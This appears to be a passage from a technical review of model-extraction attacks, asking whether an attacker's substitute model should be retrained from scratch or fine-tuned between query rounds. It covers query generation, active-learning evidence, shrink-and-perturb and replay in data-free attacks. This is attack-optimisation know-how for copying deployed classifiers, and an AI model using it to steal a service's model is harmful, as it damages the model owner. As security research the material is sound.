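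Tiny early query sets should widen the gap if the attacker trains on them for long, as small first training sets did in experiments on ordinary data. The weights learned from them may also be of little use. In Jagielski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack without MixMatch, a substitute trained on 250 of the target's answers agreed with the target on 53.61% of test images, compared with 87.37% for one trained on 4,000.

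A warm start is therefore most likely to harm an attack when the attacker gets only top labels and trains for a long time on a few seed inputs. It probably does less harm when the attacker gets full probabilities and starts with thousands of inputs.

### What would count as comparable agreement

A small difference in agreement may be due to chance, partly because the test set is finite. If the true agreement is $a$ and there are $n$ independent test inputs, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. With 64% agreement and 10,000 inputs, this is 0.48 percentage points. The difference between two such substitutes tested on separate inputs would have a standard error of about 0.68 points.

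Testing both substitutes on the same inputs usually reduces this error. Let $b$ be the share of inputs where only the restarted substitute agrees with the target, and $c$ the share where only the warm-started one does. The difference in agreement is $b-c$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If $b$ is 11% and $c$ is 9%, the restart leads by 2 points with a standard error of 0.45.

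Chance in training can matter far more. Pal and colleagues report that agreement on IMDB film reviews fell from 78.79% to 74.70% when the budget for random queries rose from 15,000 to 20,000. With 10,000 test reviews, the sampling error for this difference would be about 0.6 points, so the 4.09-point fall is much too large to come from the choice of test reviews. Restarting between rounds can't explain it either, because the random baseline trains only once. The most likely cause is chance in which reviews the attacker drew and how training turned out.

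That fall was unusually large. Across all six datasets and every selection strategy, agreement fell in 10 of the 96 steps from one budget to the next, and eight of those falls were less than 0.7 points. These counts understate the variation between runs, because the extra queries at each step would normally raise agreement and so mask some of it. The published results give one figure for each combination of dataset, strategy and budget, with no error bars.

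Results can vary much less between runs. In Stanton and colleagues' ten-trial comparison of initial weights, the standard deviations were 0.35 and 0.24 points. The spread evidently depends on the data and the training method, so a researcher has to measure it for the attack being studied.

Restarts and warm starts could reasonably count as comparable if the 95% confidence interval for their average difference in agreement lies entirely between $-1$ and $+1$ percentage points. An interval that includes zero isn't enough, because a few noisy runs could easily produce one from $-4$ to $+5$. When the substitute agrees with the target on 98% of inputs, a one-point loss would increase its disagreements by half, so the margin should be smaller there, perhaps a quarter of the restart's disagreement rate.

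The one-point margin is a judgement, but it can be compared with the effects of other choices the attacker makes. In *MExMI*, Xiao and colleagues ran ActiveThief against a CIFAR-10 classifier with three pools of candidate queries. Agreement was 90.32% when none of the pool came from the target's training images, 91.29% when half did, and 92.30% when all did. One point is therefore about what the attacker gained there by drawing half the pool from the target's training data.

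If the variation between runs is as small as in the distillation experiment, five pairs of runs would give an interval of roughly half a point either side of the average. If differences between runs typically vary as much as the IMDB result suggests, narrowing the interval to one point either side would take more than 60 pairs. That is a lot of runs for a large network, but it has precedent in extraction research. *DualCF* (2022), whose attack uses the explanations some services attach to their answers, averages agreement over 100 runs at each query budget and reports the standard deviation.

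### A fair comparison

The comparison should give both substitutes the same queries in the same order. Random queries are the simplest choice, because neither substitute influences them. The experimenter would split the queries into rounds, train one substitute with restarts and the other with warm starts, and measure each one's agreement with the target model after every round. To study an attack that selects its queries, they could record the queries from a run with restarts and reuse them for both substitutes. They should then repeat the test with queries from a warm-started run, because queries selected by one kind of substitute may suit that kind better.

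Each pair of runs should share its target, seed inputs and initial weights in round 0, so that the pair can serve as one observation in the statistics. Repeating the comparison with new seeds, new initial weights and, ideally, new targets shows how much the result depends on chance. The optimiser's state should be handled the same way between rounds for both substitutes. Normalization layers also need care, because Stanton and colleagues found that networks with identical weights could give different answers when these layers had stored different statistics during training.

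Equal computing can mean equal training over the whole attack or equal training behind the final weights. If an attack starts with 100 seeds, doubles them six times and trains for ten epochs per round, both methods process 127,000 examples in total, counting repeats. The warm-started substitute's final weights come from all of that training, but the restarted substitute's come only from the last run of 64,000. Training the last restart for about 20 epochs instead of ten would make these amounts roughly equal, but it would use more computing overall.

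The other option is to train each substitute until its validation score stops improving, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. This would show whether a warm start harms a properly trained substitute. The equal-computing version would show which method an attacker with limited time should use. Neither result can replace the other, because a warm start might do better under the ten-epoch schedule, which Juuti and colleagues describe as very short, and worse once both substitutes have converged.

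The experimenter should also report the substitute's accuracy and, separately, its agreement with the target on inputs that the target gets wrong. It would also be useful to adapt a control from Stanton and colleagues, who train a second student in the same way from an independent teacher and check how well it agrees with the first teacher. If restarts raised agreement with the original target equally for substitutes trained on an unrelated target, the gain would come from better classification rather than closer copying.

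### Why transferability may give a different answer

An attacker who wants adversarial examples cares less about whether the substitute agrees with the target on ordinary images than about how the target responds to altered ones. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) lists accuracy, fidelity and transferability as separate measures of a model-stealing attack. A warm start could affect each differently.

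Papernot and colleagues concluded from their traffic-sign attack that substitute accuracy and transferability have "no strong correlation". Their attack on MetaMind's digit classifier gives this some support. The substitute trained from MNIST seeds was 14 percentage points more accurate than the one trained from hand-drawn digits, but with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, its adversarial examples transferred only 5.5 points more often (84.24% against 78.72%). With changes of up to 0.2, the less accurate substitute's examples transferred at least as often.

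In their own test of substitute architectures, however, accuracy and transferability tended to rise together. They attacked a locally trained digit classifier with nine designs, whose accuracy ranged from 68.99% to 82.81% and whose transferability ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. The correlation between the two, calculated from their figures, is 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It is still 0.81 without the design that copies the target's architecture. The architecture may drive both measures, since removing all the convolutional layers (which detect local patterns in an image) caused the biggest drop in transferability. Even so, their traffic-sign conclusion rests on just three substitutes, and it would be rash to assume that a warm start could lower accuracy without affecting transferability.

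Higher agreement doesn't guarantee better transferability either. On MNIST, Pal and colleagues compared random queries with a strategy that picks inputs whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of inputs already chosen. The second strategy gave higher agreement at every budget, but its adversarial examples transferred less often, 47.75% of the time against 49.77% for random queries. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

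There is some evidence from distillation that a student network can come to share its teacher's weaknesses without becoming more accurate. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) compared three ResNet-18 students with a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher. The students were little or no more accurate, but adversarial images crafted on their ResNet-50 teacher fooled them more often. This is only indirect evidence for model stealing, where the attacker needs images crafted on the copy to fool the original.

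In the more directly relevant randomness experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the random choices in training barely changed agreement on ordinary test images but shifted it by several points on adversarial ones. Agreement on images of random noise also varied, from 59.0% to 65.7%. A warm start might therefore barely change agreement on the test set but still make adversarial examples transfer more or less often.

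## How the starting weights change the next queries

A controlled comparison of restarts and warm starts would give both substitutes the same queries, but in a real attack each substitute helps choose its own. The starting weights therefore affect both how well the final copy fits the answers and which answers the attacker has collected. A later restart discards the old weights but keeps the queries they helped choose, so it can undo only the first effect.

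### Generating queries from gradients

Suppose an input consists of two pixels with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. The target labels it "light" if $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ and "dark" otherwise. The substitute has learned a rough version of this rule and gives "light" the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 6x_1 + 3x_2 - 4.5.$$

To make a new query with the fast gradient sign method, the attacker shifts each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that makes the target's label less probable under the substitute. Both pixels count towards "light", so a light input loses 0.1 from each pixel and a dark one gains 0.1 on each. The attacker has one seed, (0.64, 0.58), which the target labels light. If training hardly changes the substitute, the attack goes like this:

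1. In round 1, the seed produces (0.54, 0.48), which is still light.
2. In round 2, the seed produces (0.54, 0.48) again. The input from round 1 produces (0.44, 0.38), which is dark.
3. In round 3, the light inputs produce the same results as before, and the dark one moves back up to (0.54, 0.48).

The query set now has eight entries but only three different inputs, and further rounds would add no others.

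A similar limit applies to any substitute that doesn't change at all. Let $T(x)$ be the input that the attacker generates from $x$. After $\rho$ rounds, a seed $x$ has produced only

$$x,\; T(x),\; T(T(x)),\; \dots,\; T^{\rho}(x),$$

which is at most $\rho+1$ different inputs instead of $2^{\rho}$. With 100 seeds and six doublings, the attacker would have at most 700 different inputs instead of 6,400. They could avoid paying for exact copies by checking the stored queries first, but they would still have learned much less than planned.

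Real substitutes change between rounds, so near-copies are a more realistic problem than exact copies. Suppose the substitute's gradient changes sign between rounds for only 8 of the 784 pixels in a digit image. The two new images produced from that image, one in each round, differ by 0.2 in those 8 pixels and are identical elsewhere. They are $0.2\sqrt{8} \approx 0.57$ apart, although each is $0.1\sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from the old image. If the sign changed for half the pixels, the new images would be about 4.0 apart.

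Retraining the substitute from scratch doesn't guarantee different queries. The substitute in the example is a logistic regression, which would end up with the same weights either way. A neural network would probably reach a different solution, with different gradients at the old inputs.

### Selecting queries from a pool

An attacker who selects from a pool can avoid exact repeats by removing each input once the target has answered it, but can still use several queries on nearly identical inputs. Suppose the pool for the two-pixel target contains five inputs that the target would all label light. Uncertainty sampling picks the one with $p$ closest to 0.5.

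| Input | Pixels | $p$ before any answer | $p$ if training shifts the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.50, 0.51) | 0.507 | 0.606 |
| B | (0.51, 0.50) | 0.515 | 0.611 |
| C | (0.52, 0.51) | 0.537 | 0.629 |
| D | (0.20, 0.90) | 0.354 | 0.525 |
| E | (0.90, 0.20) | 0.818 | 0.818 |

With one query per round, the attacker first picks A. If the answer barely changes the substitute, the attacker picks B and C next and gets three answers about almost the same spot. D, the only input that the substitute gets wrong, isn't queried until round 4. The last column shows what happens if training on A's answer changes the formula to $z = 5x_1 + 3x_2 - 3.6$. B and C are now clearly light, and D becomes the next query. A restart could produce this shift, and so could a warm start if training moves the weights far enough.

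The starting weights can't prevent near-copies within a single batch, because the attacker scores the whole batch with the same substitute. Gashi, Deng and Elezi (2024), in *Deep Active Learning*, tested an extreme case by putting each CIFAR-10 image in the pool two or five times. Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection, even though they restarted the network every round. Drawing 10,000 random candidates first and then choosing the 1,000 most uncertain solved most of the problem. With the ordinary pool, the random draw added 1.5 points of accuracy in the second round and at most 2 points in the fourth. It diversifies queries with much less computation than retraining a network.

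### Overlapping queries in PRADA

Juuti and colleagues noticed that gradient-based queries overlap. They trained a small network on two-dimensional toy data with three classes and plotted six successive steps of query generation, to match six rounds of Papernot and colleagues' attack. The inputs moved towards the nearest other class and, after the first step, reached no new areas. Juuti and colleagues write that this happens if the classifier is "not updated sufficiently between runs".

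Juuti and colleagues didn't compare restarts with warm starts, so this isn't evidence that a restart would do better. The update could be too small because the substitute kept its old weights, but also because the learning rate was low, training ran for too few epochs, or the substitute already predicted the new answers correctly. A warm start with enough training could avoid the overlap.

Their remedy changes the query generator but not the training. For each input, the attacker picks another class at random and moves the input towards it. A digit then has nine possible directions, so even an unchanged substitute can produce different inputs from the same image. Random targets wouldn't help in the light-and-dark example, where each input has only one other class to move towards. Juuti and colleagues also split each move into smaller steps and recalculated the gradient after each one, which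 lets some pixels change more than others.

The remedy had mixed effects on agreement (again an averaged F-score).

| Query generator | MNIST | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest other class, one step | 0.960 | 0.396 |
| Random class, one step | 0.968 | 0.261 |
| Random class, several small steps | 0.967 | 0.508 |
| Random brightness or colour changes | 0.889 | 0.639 |

The random-class versions also quadrupled the query set each round instead of doubling it, which could explain part of the difference. The generator in the last row doesn't use the substitute, so its queries would be equivalent whether the substitute was retrained from scratch or fine-tuned. On traffic signs, it gave the best agreement of the four.

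In another MNIST experiment by Juuti and colleagues, agreement on random inputs stopped rising after the sixth round of Papernot and colleagues' attack, at 6,400 inputs. Juuti and colleagues suspect that the query generator caused the plateau. It appeared with all three training settings, including those that trained the substitute for much longer than ten epochs per round. This suggests that more training alone wouldn't have restored useful variety to the queries, although they didn't measure the overlap in this experiment.

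### Random variation after a restart

A restart can change the queries just by chance. Write the uncertainty score of an input in round $t$ as

$$u_t(x) = s_t(x) + \varepsilon_t(x),$$

where $s_t(x)$ is the average score over many training runs on the same data and $\varepsilon_t(x)$ is the part due to luck in one run. A restart draws a new $\varepsilon_t$ each time, while a warm start probably carries some of the old one along. If bad luck makes the substitute overconfident about a group of inputs, a warm-started attack may ignore them for several rounds. A restart gives those inputs another chance, but it can also push uninformative inputs to the top of the list.

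Gashi and colleagues' results give some idea of how much this luck matters. They retrained the network from scratch in every round and ran each selection method five times on CIFAR-10. With uncertainty sampling, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 points at 2,000 and 3,000 labels, but only 0.2 points at 8,000. By then, chance hardly affected accuracy, even if it still affected the selections. We can't tell from these figures whether the runs chose the same images, because different selections can be equally useful.

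In *Accelerating Batch Active Learning Using Continual Learning Techniques*, Das, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly uncertainty scores from restarted networks correlated with scores from networks that kept their weights, using images outside the training set. The correlation was positive for every pair of methods in every round. They take this to mean that the methods would select similar images.

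Two substitutes can have positively correlated scores and still select quite different queries. If the scores followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.8, the substitutes would share only about 56% of the inputs in their top tenth. Much of the correlation could come from easy inputs that neither would select. The share of selected inputs common to two runs would be a better measure for an attacker.

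Two other studies disagree on how much training a model needs before it can choose useful data. *BoSS* (2026) tries out candidate batches by retraining only the network's last layer, and finds that far fewer than 200 epochs give nearly identical results. *nnActive* (2025), which studies three-dimensional medical scans, finds that queries from longer-trained models lead to significantly different performance, even after accounting for the length of the final training. On one dataset, training length determined whether active learning beat a strong random baseline. An attacker therefore can't assume that a quickly updated substitute will choose queries as well as a fully trained one.

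### Resetting and continuing in active learning

Active-learning studies that let each version of the model choose its own data measure both effects of the starting weights together. Shen, Yun and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition*, gave an early argument for keeping the weights. Their model learned to find names of people, places and organisations in text. Restarting would have required 54 full retrainings, which they considered impractical, so they mixed each new batch of sentences with the old ones and continued training for 50 passes. The model reached 99% of the best F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) with 24.9% of the English training data and 30.1% of the Chinese. They did not report results for a restarted model, which might have needed less data.

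Gashi and colleagues compared retraining from scratch with fine-tuning, using uncertainty sampling on CIFAR-10. They started with 1,000 images, added 1,000 per round and trained for 200 epochs each time. The network retrained from scratch was about 4 points more accurate in the second and third rounds. The gap then shrank until both networks did equally well. They recommend retraining from scratch, especially in the first few rounds.

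Das and colleagues compared restarts, warm starts on all the data, and several forms of replay on six tasks, including skin-disease images, product reviews, grammar judgements and cell types. The table gives accuracy at the largest labelling budget. "Simple replay" continues training from the old weights on a mix of new examples and a random sample of old ones. The speed-up is the restart's training time divided by the other method's.

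| Task | Restart | Warm start (speed-up) | Simple replay (speed-up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.9% | 94.4% (1.5×) | 94.9% (2.8×) |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 94.1% (1.1×) | 93.7% (6.5×) |
| Skin diseases | 70.9% | 71.3% (2.0×) | 67.5% (3.4×) |
| Product reviews | 94.1% | 93.1% (1.0×) | 93.8% (4.9×) |
| Grammar | 77.3% | 77.2% (1.8×) | 77.3% (6.1×) |
| Cell types | 89.9% | 88.1% (1.9×) | 91.0% (3.4×) |

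Warm starts scored at least a point lower than restarts on two tasks and came within about half a point of them on the other four. They saved little time on several tasks because the network still had to go through all the old data.

The CIFAR-10 results don't contradict those of Gashi and colleagues. Das and colleagues report accuracy from 5,000 labels upward, whereas the 4-point gap appeared at 2,000 and 3,000. Their training also included random flips and crops, which may reduce the harm from a warm start. (A table in their appendix lists the CIFAR-10 warm-start figures as ordinary restarts, so one of the labels may be wrong, but the two sets of figures differ by at most half a point.)

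Warm starts scored much higher than restarts with two other selection rules on CIFAR-10. At 5,000 labels, one rule gave 83.1% after a warm start and 75.1% after a restart, and the other gave 82.8% and 72.5%. Better queries probably don't explain such large gaps. At the same budget, restarted networks reached 81.0% and 82.0% under two further rules, while warm starts scored between 81.7% and 83.1% under all four. A problem in training the restarted networks seems more likely, so these two results only weakly support warm starts.

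Das and colleagues also trained a network on only the newest batch in each round, and it forgot the earlier batches badly. It did worse on every old batch except the first, which was chosen randomly, than on unseen validation images. Uncertainty sampling picks hard images, so the network was forgetting the examples that had been hardest to learn. Its validation accuracy stopped improving even as more data arrived.

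*Effective Evaluation of Deep Active Learning on Image Classification Tasks* (Beck et al., 2021) is often cited in favour of retraining from scratch. *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (Omar, Rozenshtein et al., 2026) cites it for the finding that continuing from old weights harms generalization mainly in early rounds, which fits the results on CIFAR-10.

Omar and colleagues used this pattern to design HybridAL, which restarts in early rounds and later switches permanently to warm starts. It switches once a signal, such as validation accuracy or a statistic of the weights, has changed by less than a set threshold for several rounds in a row. They tested it with three pretrained language models on six text-classification tasks, with five runs of each combination. Each run began with 200 labels and added 32 in each of 25 rounds. Because the models were pretrained, the early rounds restarted from the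 pretrained checkpoint instead of random weights.

HybridAL's final F1 score was at most 0.010 below that of restarting or warm-starting every round, a difference within statistical error. It took up to 49% less time than restarting every round. Restarted models gave more reliable probabilities, and HybridAL kept much of that advantage. This could matter for uncertainty sampling, which ranks inputs by the model's probabilities, but Omar and colleagues say it is still unknown whether more reliable probabilities lead to better queries.

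Active learning researchers still differ on whether to retrain from scratch or fine-tune between rounds. *CÆNL* (2026) keeps both the weights and the optimiser's momentum, and restarts only the learning-rate schedule. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) says that repeated training from scratch takes too much compute to be practical for large models and datasets.

### Which findings should carry over

The results on forgetting and training time should apply to extraction because they depend on how the network learns, not on who supplies the labels. If an attacker trains the substitute only on the newest uncertain queries, it will probably forget much of what it learned from the old answers.

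The finding that restarts help most in early rounds also seems likely to apply to model stealing, but the early phase may last longer in an attack. Omar and colleagues argue that a warm start becomes safer as each new batch makes up a smaller share of the training set. That share fell from 14% to 3% in their experiments, but it falls from 41% to 9% in ActiveThief with a budget of 20,000 queries. In an attack that doubles its query set each round, new inputs always make up half the set. A rule like HybridAL's might therefore switch to warm starts late in ActiveThief and never in a doubling attack.

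HybridAL also needs more labels than its published budget of 1,000 training labels. Omar and colleagues use between 477 and 1,596 further labels for validation, which they don't count towards that budget. An attacker would have to get these labels through extra queries to the target, or set aside part of the query budget for them, as ActiveThief does.

Repeating a query is less useful with a target model than with human annotators. A second annotator may correct the first one's mistake, but an attacker learns nothing by sending the same input again to a target that always gives the same answer. Querying near-copies of an input is informative mainly when the target's decision boundary runs between them.

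The active-learning studies above select real examples from a pool, so they are most relevant to attacks like ActiveThief. They don't test whether a warm start makes gradient-generated inputs overlap. Their pools also resemble their test data, unlike ActiveThief's pool of ImageNet pictures. With a pool like ActiveThief's, the queries might depend more on the starting weights, because the substitute's uncertainty about unfamiliar images could vary more between training runs.

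### Warm starts for selection and one final restart

An attacker could use warm starts while choosing queries, then train the final substitute from scratch on the whole query set. If a warm start takes half as many epochs as a restart, each example in a warm-started round counts as half an example. ActiveThief's total over all rounds would then fall from 99,000 examples to 58,500, saving about 41% of the training. For six doublings from 100 seeds, the total would fall from 12,700 to 9,600, saving only 24%, because the last run is a larger share of the training.

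This policy removes any damage that the old weights do to the final fit, but it can't improve the queries already selected using the warm-started substitutes. It makes the most sense if a warm start lowers accuracy but leaves the ranking of inputs mostly unchanged. The correlations that Das and colleagues report give it some support, while the *nnActive* results are a reason for caution.

*nnActive* also comes closest to testing the policy. It considers using short training runs to choose data and one long run at the end, and concludes that this is probably feasible. But it varies the length of training, not the starting weights, so it can't show what a final restart adds.

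*Active Learning with Partial Feedback* (2018) uses a related schedule for a learner that asks yes-or-no questions about an image's class. On Tiny ImageNet, it trains the network from scratch after every 30,000 questions and calls this "crucial for good performance". In one experiment, it also continued training for five epochs after every 3,000 questions, so that recent answers could inform the next questions. Only two of the selection strategies seemed to benefit, so fine-tuning between restarts doesn't always improve the queries.

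*Deep Active Learning by Leveraging Training Dynamics* (2021) chooses data by predicting how they would change the network's training from its current weights. The method outperformed other strategies by more when the network kept those weights than when it was retrained from scratch. If an attacker chose queries this way, retraining the substitute from scratch at the end would discard the weights the queries were chosen for.

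To test how warm starts affect queries in model extraction, a researcher could record the queries from one attack with restarts and one with warm starts, then train a final substitute from scratch on each set. A consistent difference in how often the final substitutes agree with the target model would show whether warm starts led to better or worse queries.

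## Methods between a full restart and plain fine-tuning

An attacker can compromise between a full restart and plain fine-tuning by shrinking the old weights before each round, keeping them but training on old answers along with the new ones, or returning to the same pretrained weights every time.

| Method | Starting weights in round $t$ | Data in round $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink-and-perturb | $\lambda\theta_{t-1}$ plus random noise | the whole query set, $D_t$ |
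| Replay | $\theta_{t-1}$ | the newest pairs, $N_t$, and a sample of earlier ones |
| Checkpoint restart | the pretrained weights, $c$ | the whole query set, $D_t$ |

Extraction papers use replay, and at least one probably uses checkpoint restarts. Nobody seems to have tried shrink-and-perturb on a substitute, so all the evidence for it comes from ordinary training.

### Shrinking the weights without changing the answers

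Ash and Adams proposed shrink-and-perturb to close the warm-start gap. When new data arrive, they move every weight towards zero and add a little noise before training on the whole dataset:

$$\theta_t^{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{t-1} + p_t, \qquad p_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of each weight that is kept, not the size of a pixel change. In practice, the noise is the weights of a freshly initialized network multiplied by a small number, the noise scale. Setting $\lambda = 0$ and the noise scale to 1 would give an ordinary restart, while $\lambda = 1$ with no noise would give a warm start.

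Shrinking can leave every predicted label unchanged. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and no biases (constants added to each unit's input). The hidden units use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For the input $x = (1, 1)$:

1. The first hidden unit computes $2x_1 - x_2 = 1$, and the second computes $-x_1 + 3x_2 = 2$. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone.
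2. The score for "cat" is $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 5$, and the score for "dog" is $1 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 3$. The network answers "cat" with a probability of 88%.
3. Now halve all eight weights. The hidden units give 0.5 and 1, and the scores become 1.25 and 0.75.
4. The network still answers "cat", but with a probability of only 62%.

Both scores fell to a quarter of their old values because the signal passed through two layers of halved weights. More generally, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda z) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $\lambda$, so scaling the weights in all $L$ layers of a network by $\lambda$ multiplies every score by $\lambda^L$. Because this factor is positive and the same for every score, the highest score stays the highest.

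The lower confidence is useful because it restores gradients on examples the network has already learned. In the earlier example, a new image with a probability of 0.30 had a gradient 70 times as large as an old one with 0.99. Halving the weights of a two-layer network with two classes would change those probabilities to 0.45 and 0.76, making the new image's gradient only about 2.3 times as large. The old image would again affect training, although the network would still classify it correctly.

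The exact result does not hold for networks with biases. Shrinking multiplies a bias in the last layer by $\lambda$ but multiplies a signal that has passed through two layers by $\lambda^2$, so the bias gains relative influence. Ash and Adams found that this did little harm in practice. A simple network with biases lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 only when $\lambda$ was below 0.6, and a ResNet tolerated even stronger shrinking because its normalization layers compensate for the change in scale.

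For a substitute without biases or normalization, shrinking alone would therefore not change agreement with the target, which depends only on labels. The noise could change a few labels. An attacker should still choose the next queries before shrinking, because with more than two classes, flattening the probabilities can change which inputs look most uncertain.

### Accuracy and training time

When Ash and Adams added 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a time, shrink-and-perturb with $\lambda = 0.6$ and a noise scale of 0.01 matched the accuracy of restarts and trained much faster. With some smaller values of $\lambda$, it was more accurate than restarts and still faster.

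They also varied $\lambda$ and the noise scale together. Accuracy tended to rise as $\lambda$ fell, but training took longer, because the starting point lay further from the old solution. Adding noise after shrinking often improved accuracy and also shortened training. Some combinations of strong shrinking and little noise left weights too small for the network to learn at all. (Readers who consult the learning curves in the appendix should note that several captions swap the meanings of $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$.)

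Noise without shrinking works less well. In their two-stage experiment on CIFAR-10, Ash and Adams added noise of different sizes to a warm start.

| Starting weights for the second stage | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights, no noise | 50.8% | 13.6 minutes |
| Old weights, noise of 0.00001 | 49.9% | 14.6 minutes |
| Old weights, noise of 0.0001 | 52.9% | 16.5 minutes |
| Old weights, noise of 0.001 | 53.5% | 38.0 minutes |
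| Old weights, noise of 0.01 | 54.4% | 165.3 minutes |
| Random weights | 55.2% | 34.0 minutes |

Ash and Adams conclude that noise alone drastically increases training time without fully closing the accuracy gap. That is true of the largest amount of noise, which took almost five times as long as a restart. But noise of 0.0001 recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy in about half the time a restart took. The exact share is uncertain because the standard deviations are about one point, but an attacker short of time might still choose this option.

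Ash and Adams found no benefit in two methods that treat the last layer separately. Shrinking and perturbing only that layer did no better than an ordinary warm start. Training only that layer on the full dataset, and then the whole network, reached 50.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 52.5% for an ordinary warm start and 56.0% for a restart.

A method may beat a restart even if the old weights contain nothing worth keeping. Ash and Adams trained a ResNet on all of CIFAR-10, then applied shrink-and-perturb and retrained it on the same data for twenty rounds, and accuracy rose modestly. Some of the benefit is therefore a form of regularization, which a restarted network could receive too. Regularization can't account for all of it, since shrink-and-perturb also narrowed the gap between fine-tuned and restarted networks when they were trained with a strong penalty on large weights.

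The published gains from shrink-and-perturb also come from experiments without data augmentation. If *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* is right that the warm-start gap disappears under standard training, an attacker who uses augmentation would gain little from shrink-and-perturb.

### Successors to shrink-and-perturb

Shrink-and-perturb weakens useful and useless weights alike. Shin and colleagues developed DASH, short for Direction-Aware SHrinking, to forget memorized noise and keep learned features. It compares the direction of a group of weights $w$ with the direction in which the loss gradient $g$ would push them, using the cosine similarity

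$$\cos(w, -g) = \frac{-\,w \cdot g}{\|w\|\,\|g\|}.$$

A value near 1 means that training on the current data would strengthen those weights, so DASH leaves them mostly intact. It shrinks weights more when the value is lower. Shin and colleagues tested DASH on image classification and reported better accuracy and faster training. DASH adds little computation because the attacker needs to compute a gradient on the query set only once per round.

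DASH has become a standard comparison in later work on plasticity. *FIRE*, itself a method for partly reinitializing a network, applies DASH whenever new data arrive. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) applies it between training stages, and also compares a full reset to the network's original starting weights at each stage. Its own method changes how the network's units respond during training instead of editing the weights between stages. These papers study whether a network can keep learning, and none involves a target model.

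Shrinking has also helped when the network grows. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) starts a larger language model from a smaller one by shrinking the copied weights, filling the new positions with zeros and adding noise. Across three starting checkpoints, three training budgets and several model sizes, shrinking each copied weight to 20–40% of its original value usually gave the lowest validation loss. Adding noise worked substantially better than filling with zeros alone.

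This could suit an attacker because the best size of substitute may change as answers accumulate. When Oliynyk and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 trained without pretraining, a ResNet-18 substitute agreed with it on 82.50% of test images after 1,000 queries, compared with 78.74% for a ResNet-34 substitute. After 45,000 queries, the figures were nearly equal, at 93.40% and 93.50%. An attacker might start with a small network to choose better early queries and move to a larger one later. An ordinary warm start doesn't allow this, because the old weights don't fit the new network. Whether a grown substitute would copy a target well is unknown, and the low validation losses come from training on far more text than an attacker could normally buy.

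ActiveThief would be the natural method for testing shrink-and-perturb on extraction because it already sets aside answers for validation. The attacker could use those answers to choose $\lambda$ and the noise scale without making more queries.

### Why data-free attacks forget

Most data-free attacks train one substitute from beginning to end and never restart it. The generator that produces the queries also changes during the attack. It is usually trained to produce inputs on which models differ, so once the substitute has learned one kind of input, the generator shifts to another.

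This makes fine-tuning on new data alone risky. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the substitute's average error on earlier inputs and $L_{\text{new}}$ its error on the newest batch. A small training step with learning rate $\eta$ on the new batch changes the old error by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step on new data also lowers the old error, but if they conflict, the step raises it. Suppose the substitute has only two weights, with $\nabla L_{\text{old}} = (1, 0)$, $\nabla L_{\text{new}} = (-0.5, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The step on new data raises the old error by about 0.05, and a following step on old data would lower it by about 0.1. Without steps on old data, training doesn't correct these increases, and a long series of them can erase what the substitute learned earlier,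 which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

ActiveThief, by comparison, selects queries from a fixed pool of images, so new queries tend to resemble old ones more closely. The active-learning results suggest that choosing hard examples can still cause forgetting in this setting. With a generator, the inputs themselves also shift.

The attacker may not notice the forgetting, since a data-free attack has no realistic images for testing. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* gives an example from DisGUIDE, an earlier data-free attack. On CIFAR-10, its substitute had an accuracy of 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million, so an attacker who stopped at the earlier point would have had a substitute more than 22 points less accurate.

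### New queries, then replay

The paper's own attack, MetaDFME, alternates between learning from new answers and rehearsing old ones. It uses two substitutes that train separately on the same data. When they disagree about an input, at least one of them must differ from the target, so the target's answer is certain to teach one of them something. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Copy the generator and train the copy for two steps, so that it produces inputs on which the substitutes disagree while covering the classes evenly.
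2. Move the original generator part of the way towards the copy.
3. For $q$ steps, produce a batch of inputs with the copy, query the target, store the pairs in a memory buffer and train the substitutes on them.
4. For $r$ steps, draw a random batch from the buffer and train the substitutes on that.

Steps 1 and 2 are meant to reduce the shift in the queries. The update is $\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G + \epsilon(\hat\theta_G - \theta_G)$, where $\theta_G$ is the original generator's weights, $\hat\theta_G$ is the copy's weights, and $\epsilon$ controls how far the original moves. The copy can adapt to the substitutes' current weaknesses while the original retains patterns that were useful in many iterations. Step 4 is meant to keep the remaining shifts from erasing what the substitutes learned.

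How much rehearsal does each answer get? Suppose the buffer holds $M$ pairs, batches contain $B$ pairs, and new pairs replace old ones once the buffer is full. A pair then stays for $M/B$ new batches on average. In that time there are $(M/B)(r/q)$ replay steps, and each draws the pair with probability $B/M$. The expected number of replays is

$$\frac{M}{B}\cdot\frac{r}{q}\cdot\frac{B}{M} = \frac{r}{q}.$$

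A larger buffer spreads the replays of each answer over a longer period but doesn't add any. With equal numbers of new and replay steps, an answer would be used in two training steps on average, once when it is new and once later. Answers stored before the buffer fills up are used more often. In either case, this is a tiny fraction of the training each answer gets in ActiveThief, where a single round on images lasts at least 100 epochs.

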